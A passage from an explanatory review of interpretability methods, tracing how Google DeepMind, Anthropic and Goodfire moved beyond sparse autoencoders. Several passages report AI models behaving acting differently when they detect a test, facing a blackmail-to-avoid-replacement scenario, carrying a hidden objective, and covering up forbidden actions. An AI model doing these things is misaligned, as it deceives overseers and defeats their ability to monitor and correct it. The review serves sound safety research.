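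| November 2026 | Steering vectors at several strengths and in sums | Effects need not scale or add |

Researchers began testing the assumption that each feature is a single direction before most of the variants existed. Circular representations of cyclic concepts had been published before the TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka papers, all of which kept one direction per latent. That choice was defensible in 2024, when the known exceptions were a few cyclic concepts that an SAE could cover with several latents. It became harder to defend as researchers found more concepts with curved representations.

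The second assumption had much less evidence behind it before 2025: toy models, some probing results, and neurons that researchers couldn't explain with the tools of 2023. According to inneratom-ai, the groundwork for the recent studies came only in November 2025, when researchers at Transluce showed that circuits made of neurons can be both sparse and faithful to the model. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues had asked for a statistical test of superposition. Neither the neuron audits nor the SAE results amount to one, because there is no agreed way to count a network's features.

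## How did research groups respond to the evidence?

Research groups responded in several ways, which don't fit neatly with Kuhn's view that scientists give up a framework only when they have another to replace it. Some kept fixing problems with SAEs. Google DeepMind kept SAEs as one tool among several but stopped trying to perfect them, without adopting a rival theory of what networks are made of. Groups at Anthropic and Goodfire tried to explain networks in other units, such as sentences, pieces of the weights, or individual neurons. Anthropic did all of these things to some degree.

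### Google DeepMind lowers the priority of SAEs

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues reported that SAEs had performed worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests. They said this result alone was not enough to change their plans, but the pattern of similar results elsewhere worried them more. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where SAEs outperform other methods.

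The team had also come to doubt the original goal. They were unsure whether a network has a set of "true concepts" at all, and they thought current SAEs were far from finding one. But they didn't call SAEs useless, because they found it extremely hard to tell fundamental flaws from fixable ones. They based their decision mainly on the amount of effort involved. The field's large effort on SAEs had made sense if SAEs were going to transform the rest of interpretability, and the team no longer expected that.

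In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained a broader change in the team's approach. The team had given up complete reverse-engineering of networks as its main aim and would now judge its work by "proxy tasks", which are concrete problems that stand in for real safety goals. One example is finding a hidden goal that another team has trained into a model. Such tasks differ from proxy metrics such as reconstruction error. According to Wiblin, who interviewed the team's leader, Neel Nanda, in 2025, Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead.

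Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity in SAEs, which its post calls a tactical error in hindsight. The team had wanted to know whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable, but felt it had learned little either way in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*. Its new designs reduced reconstruction error, but nobody could say how low the error needed to be or what a lower error would let a researcher do. The team learned more from practical tasks. It concluded that SAEs are good at finding things nobody was looking for, but that a researcher who already knows what to study should build a dataset instead.

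One of its examples comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, largely because it recognized that it was being tested. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Google DeepMind's researchers say that a year earlier they would have predicted that SAEs would make this kind of steering easier. They present this single case as an illustration of their views, not the reason for them.

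Some critics think the new standard has its own bias. One commenter on the post argued that nobody could have planned the most important discoveries around their uses, since Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that interpretability methods require more resources than simpler methods but have to beat them on the same tasks, so the research that survives may not be the research that produced understanding. Google DeepMind partly agrees. It wants some of the field to keep doing curiosity-driven work, and it accepts proxy tasks that test understanding, such as predicting what an intervention will do.

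The objection matters for SAEs because performing well on a task is different from finding a network's features. A team that measures only task performance can learn when to stop using SAEs without learning which of the three assumptions failed. Google DeepMind changed its standard of success without answering that question, which isn't a paradigm change as Kuhn described it.

### Gemma Scope 2

Later the same month, the Google DeepMind team released its largest collection of SAEs so far. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* acknowledges that the team had deprioritised fundamental research on such tools. The team released the collection because of demand from other researchers. McDougall and colleagues cite a surge of work that used SAEs to study how models carry out complex, multi-step behaviour.

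The release shows that keeping a method as a tool can still involve large-scale work. Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2* quotes the company as saying it stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters. The first Gemma Scope needed about a fifth as much storage. Every SAE for a base model also has a version trained further for the chat model, as Smith and colleagues had recommended. Google DeepMind (2025) hopes that others will use the collection to audit AI agents and investigate jailbreaks, hallucinations and sycophancy.

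### Anthropic moves from parts to circuits

Gemma Scope 2 also includes transcoders, a relative of the SAE that Anthropic had used to study how models compute their answers. An SAE rebuilds an activation from itself. A transcoder takes the input x of an MLP block and predicts the block's output:

MLP(x) ≈ W_dec z + b_dec

Again, z is a list of latents computed from x. A researcher can therefore use the latents in place of the block's neurons and follow how one latent affects another. A cross-layer transcoder also lets each latent contribute to the outputs of several later MLP blocks.

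In March 2025, Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing*, which describes a way to trace a model's computation step by step on a single prompt. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which latents influenced which others on the way to the answer. Researchers used it to discover that a model had planned the rhyme "rabbit" in advance.

Researchers use transcoder latents to explain a step of computation instead of the contents of an activation. They still assume that a sparse sum of learned directions can describe that step. Google DeepMind found that transcoders have similar strengths and weaknesses to SAEs and thinks the same lessons probably apply to both.

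### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Anthropic proposed replacing the list of latents with text. Its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that SAEs had taught the company a lot but "don't speak for themselves", because a person or another model still has to work out what each latent means.

The technical paper describes an autoencoder made of two language models. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a short description of it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recover h:

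loss = average of ‖h − reconstruction from the text‖²

(Subhash Kantamneni, one of the paper's lead authors, had earlier led the study of SAE probes on 113 datasets.)

The reconstructor can be trained on this error by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer can't, because its output is separate words, so the team trained it by reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the descriptions that lead to better reconstructions more likely.

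This loss does not require the text to be readable or true. The verbalizer wrote nonsense without preparation, so the team first trained both copies on summaries of the text that had produced each activation, which gave an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised this to 0.6 to 0.8, while a penalty discouraged the verbalizer from drifting too far from its earlier style. To check whether the descriptions carried information in a private code, the team paraphrased them, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

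### What the descriptions found in an audit

Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The method's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model produced any, and before anything in the prompt suggested it. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and then found such examples in the data.

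In another case, the researchers gave the model a calculator rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The new method's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph, the older method, supported this explanation by showing that a latent for numbers ending in 91 had outweighed one for numbers ending in 92.

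Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that the model recognized a test without saying so. In one test, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. It declined and never mentioned suspecting a test, but the descriptions contained the phrase "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Nobody can verify such a statement directly, so the team checked whether these signs became more or less common when expected. They were more common in tests than in real use, and less common when the team made the tests more realistic. The method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing evaluations.

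The last test used the model from Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, which had a hidden objective. AI agents given the descriptions found the cause of the model's behaviour more often than agents with other tools, and could do so without the model's training data. This addresses a weakness that Google DeepMind had noticed in the original game, where the human teams had the data and could sometimes succeed by searching it for suspicious documents.

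The descriptions also contain many false statements. They may name a particular king when the text mentions only the dynasty, or quote sentences that aren't there. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training even as explained variance rose, so reconstruction is an imperfect proxy here too. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more reliable than those that didn't. Researchers can check claims about the text by reading it, but they can't check claims about what the model was planning that way.

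An SAE latent's activation is a definite number, but its label may be wrong. Natural language autoencoders are easier to use and don't assume that activations are sparse sums of directions, but each conclusion drawn from them needs separate confirmation. On this evidence, they are more useful for finding possible explanations than for confirming them.

### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic introduced another alternative in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, lists words from the model's vocabulary that an activation in a middle layer represents. It improves on an older technique called the logit lens, which treats the activation as if it came from the last layer:

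logit lens: scores = U · norm(h)

J-lens: scores = U · norm(Jh)

Here norm is the model's final rescaling step, and U is the matrix that normally turns the last activation into a score for each possible next token. The logit lens works badly if the model represents things differently in different layers. The J-lens corrects for this with J, a matrix of derivatives averaged over many positions in many texts, which estimates how a small change in h would affect later activations.

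This method needs no learned dictionary, so there are no dead latents to revive. But it can express what it finds only in tokens, so concepts without their own word may be hard to detect. It also keeps part of the older approach. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* describes a related idea, J-space, as consisting of sparse linear combinations of directions tied to the vocabulary. The reviewer thought the method was clearly finding something significant, but warned against reading too much into explanations made after the fact.

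Early results also varied. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that an attempt to reproduce the method on GPT-2, a small model, failed. In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version. It groups similar activations, calculates a separate J for each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. This version was better than the original at revealing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

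### Anthropic's new priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic announced that its interpretability team had changed direction over the previous year. The team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research on model cognition at different levels of abstraction.

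Lindsey first cites changes in the models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models leave more of their reasoning unwritten, people who read only the output will miss more problems. Models have also attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why.

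Anthropic's new priorities resemble Google DeepMind's, but Google DeepMind gave disappointing SAE results as one reason for its change. Anthropic's stated reasons are about urgent needs and would apply even if SAEs had worked perfectly, so its change doesn't imply a judgment about SAEs.

### Weights and neurons

Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, have made a sharper break with SAEs. Lee Sharkey's team there works on parameter decomposition. In the simplest case, this method writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

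W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

Parameter decomposition trains a set of parts that together reproduce the original weights, with only a few needed on any one input. A part counts as unneeded if removing it leaves the network's output almost unchanged. An SAE can learn a pattern that is common in the text but plays no role in the network. This is harder with parameter decomposition, because its parts have to carry out the network's computation. The method still relies on sparsity, and researchers must decide how many parts to allow and how much change in the output to tolerate.

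Cammarata, also at Goodfire, would skip the decomposition and study neurons. He accepts that if networks really were tangled, training something like an SAE might be the only option, so his proposal depends on the disputed evidence that most neurons are already understandable. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praised the experiments but noted that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques work on models whose designs are secret. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

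These alternatives keep different amounts of the SAE framework:

| Method | Units of explanation | Does it treat activations as sparse sums of directions? |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | Learned latents | Yes, for the output of MLP blocks |
| Natural language autoencoder | Sentences | No |
| Jacobian lens | Vocabulary tokens | Only in the analysis of J-space |
| Parameter decomposition | Parts of the weights | No, but it expects few parts to matter at once |
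| Direct study of neurons | Neurons | No |

None of these alternatives has yet fully replaced SAEs. They explain different things, and no study has compared all of them on the same tasks.

### The case for repairing SAEs

Some researchers continue to improve SAEs because they think the remaining faults may come from training. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results support this view, because SAEs fell short on their artificial data even though it fit the method's assumptions. A benchmark with known answers also lets researchers check whether a repair works. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's recovery principle offers a more theoretical reason for optimism.

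Other researchers have a practical reason to keep working on SAEs: when they investigate an odd behaviour, they can try several methods and see whether the results agree. In June 2026, Anthropic called SAEs "a valuable tool" and introduced the turn-averaged version. Its *Transformer Circuits Thread* also lists an October 2025 update on how to initialize dictionaries. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of models, added more SAEs in June 2026, the J-lens in July and 8.6 million neurons in November.

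This practical case supports using SAEs more than designing new ones, because a researcher looking for unexpected behaviour may do just as well with existing SAEs. Smith and colleagues want future SAE work to focus much less on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. They recommend choosing a known fault, finding its cause, and checking that a change reduces it, and they name Matryoshka SAEs as a promising example. They would also welcome SAEs that are slightly worse but take much less compute to train. The team said it might return to SAE research if someone made significant progress on the core problems, or if it found an especially important question it could realistically answer.
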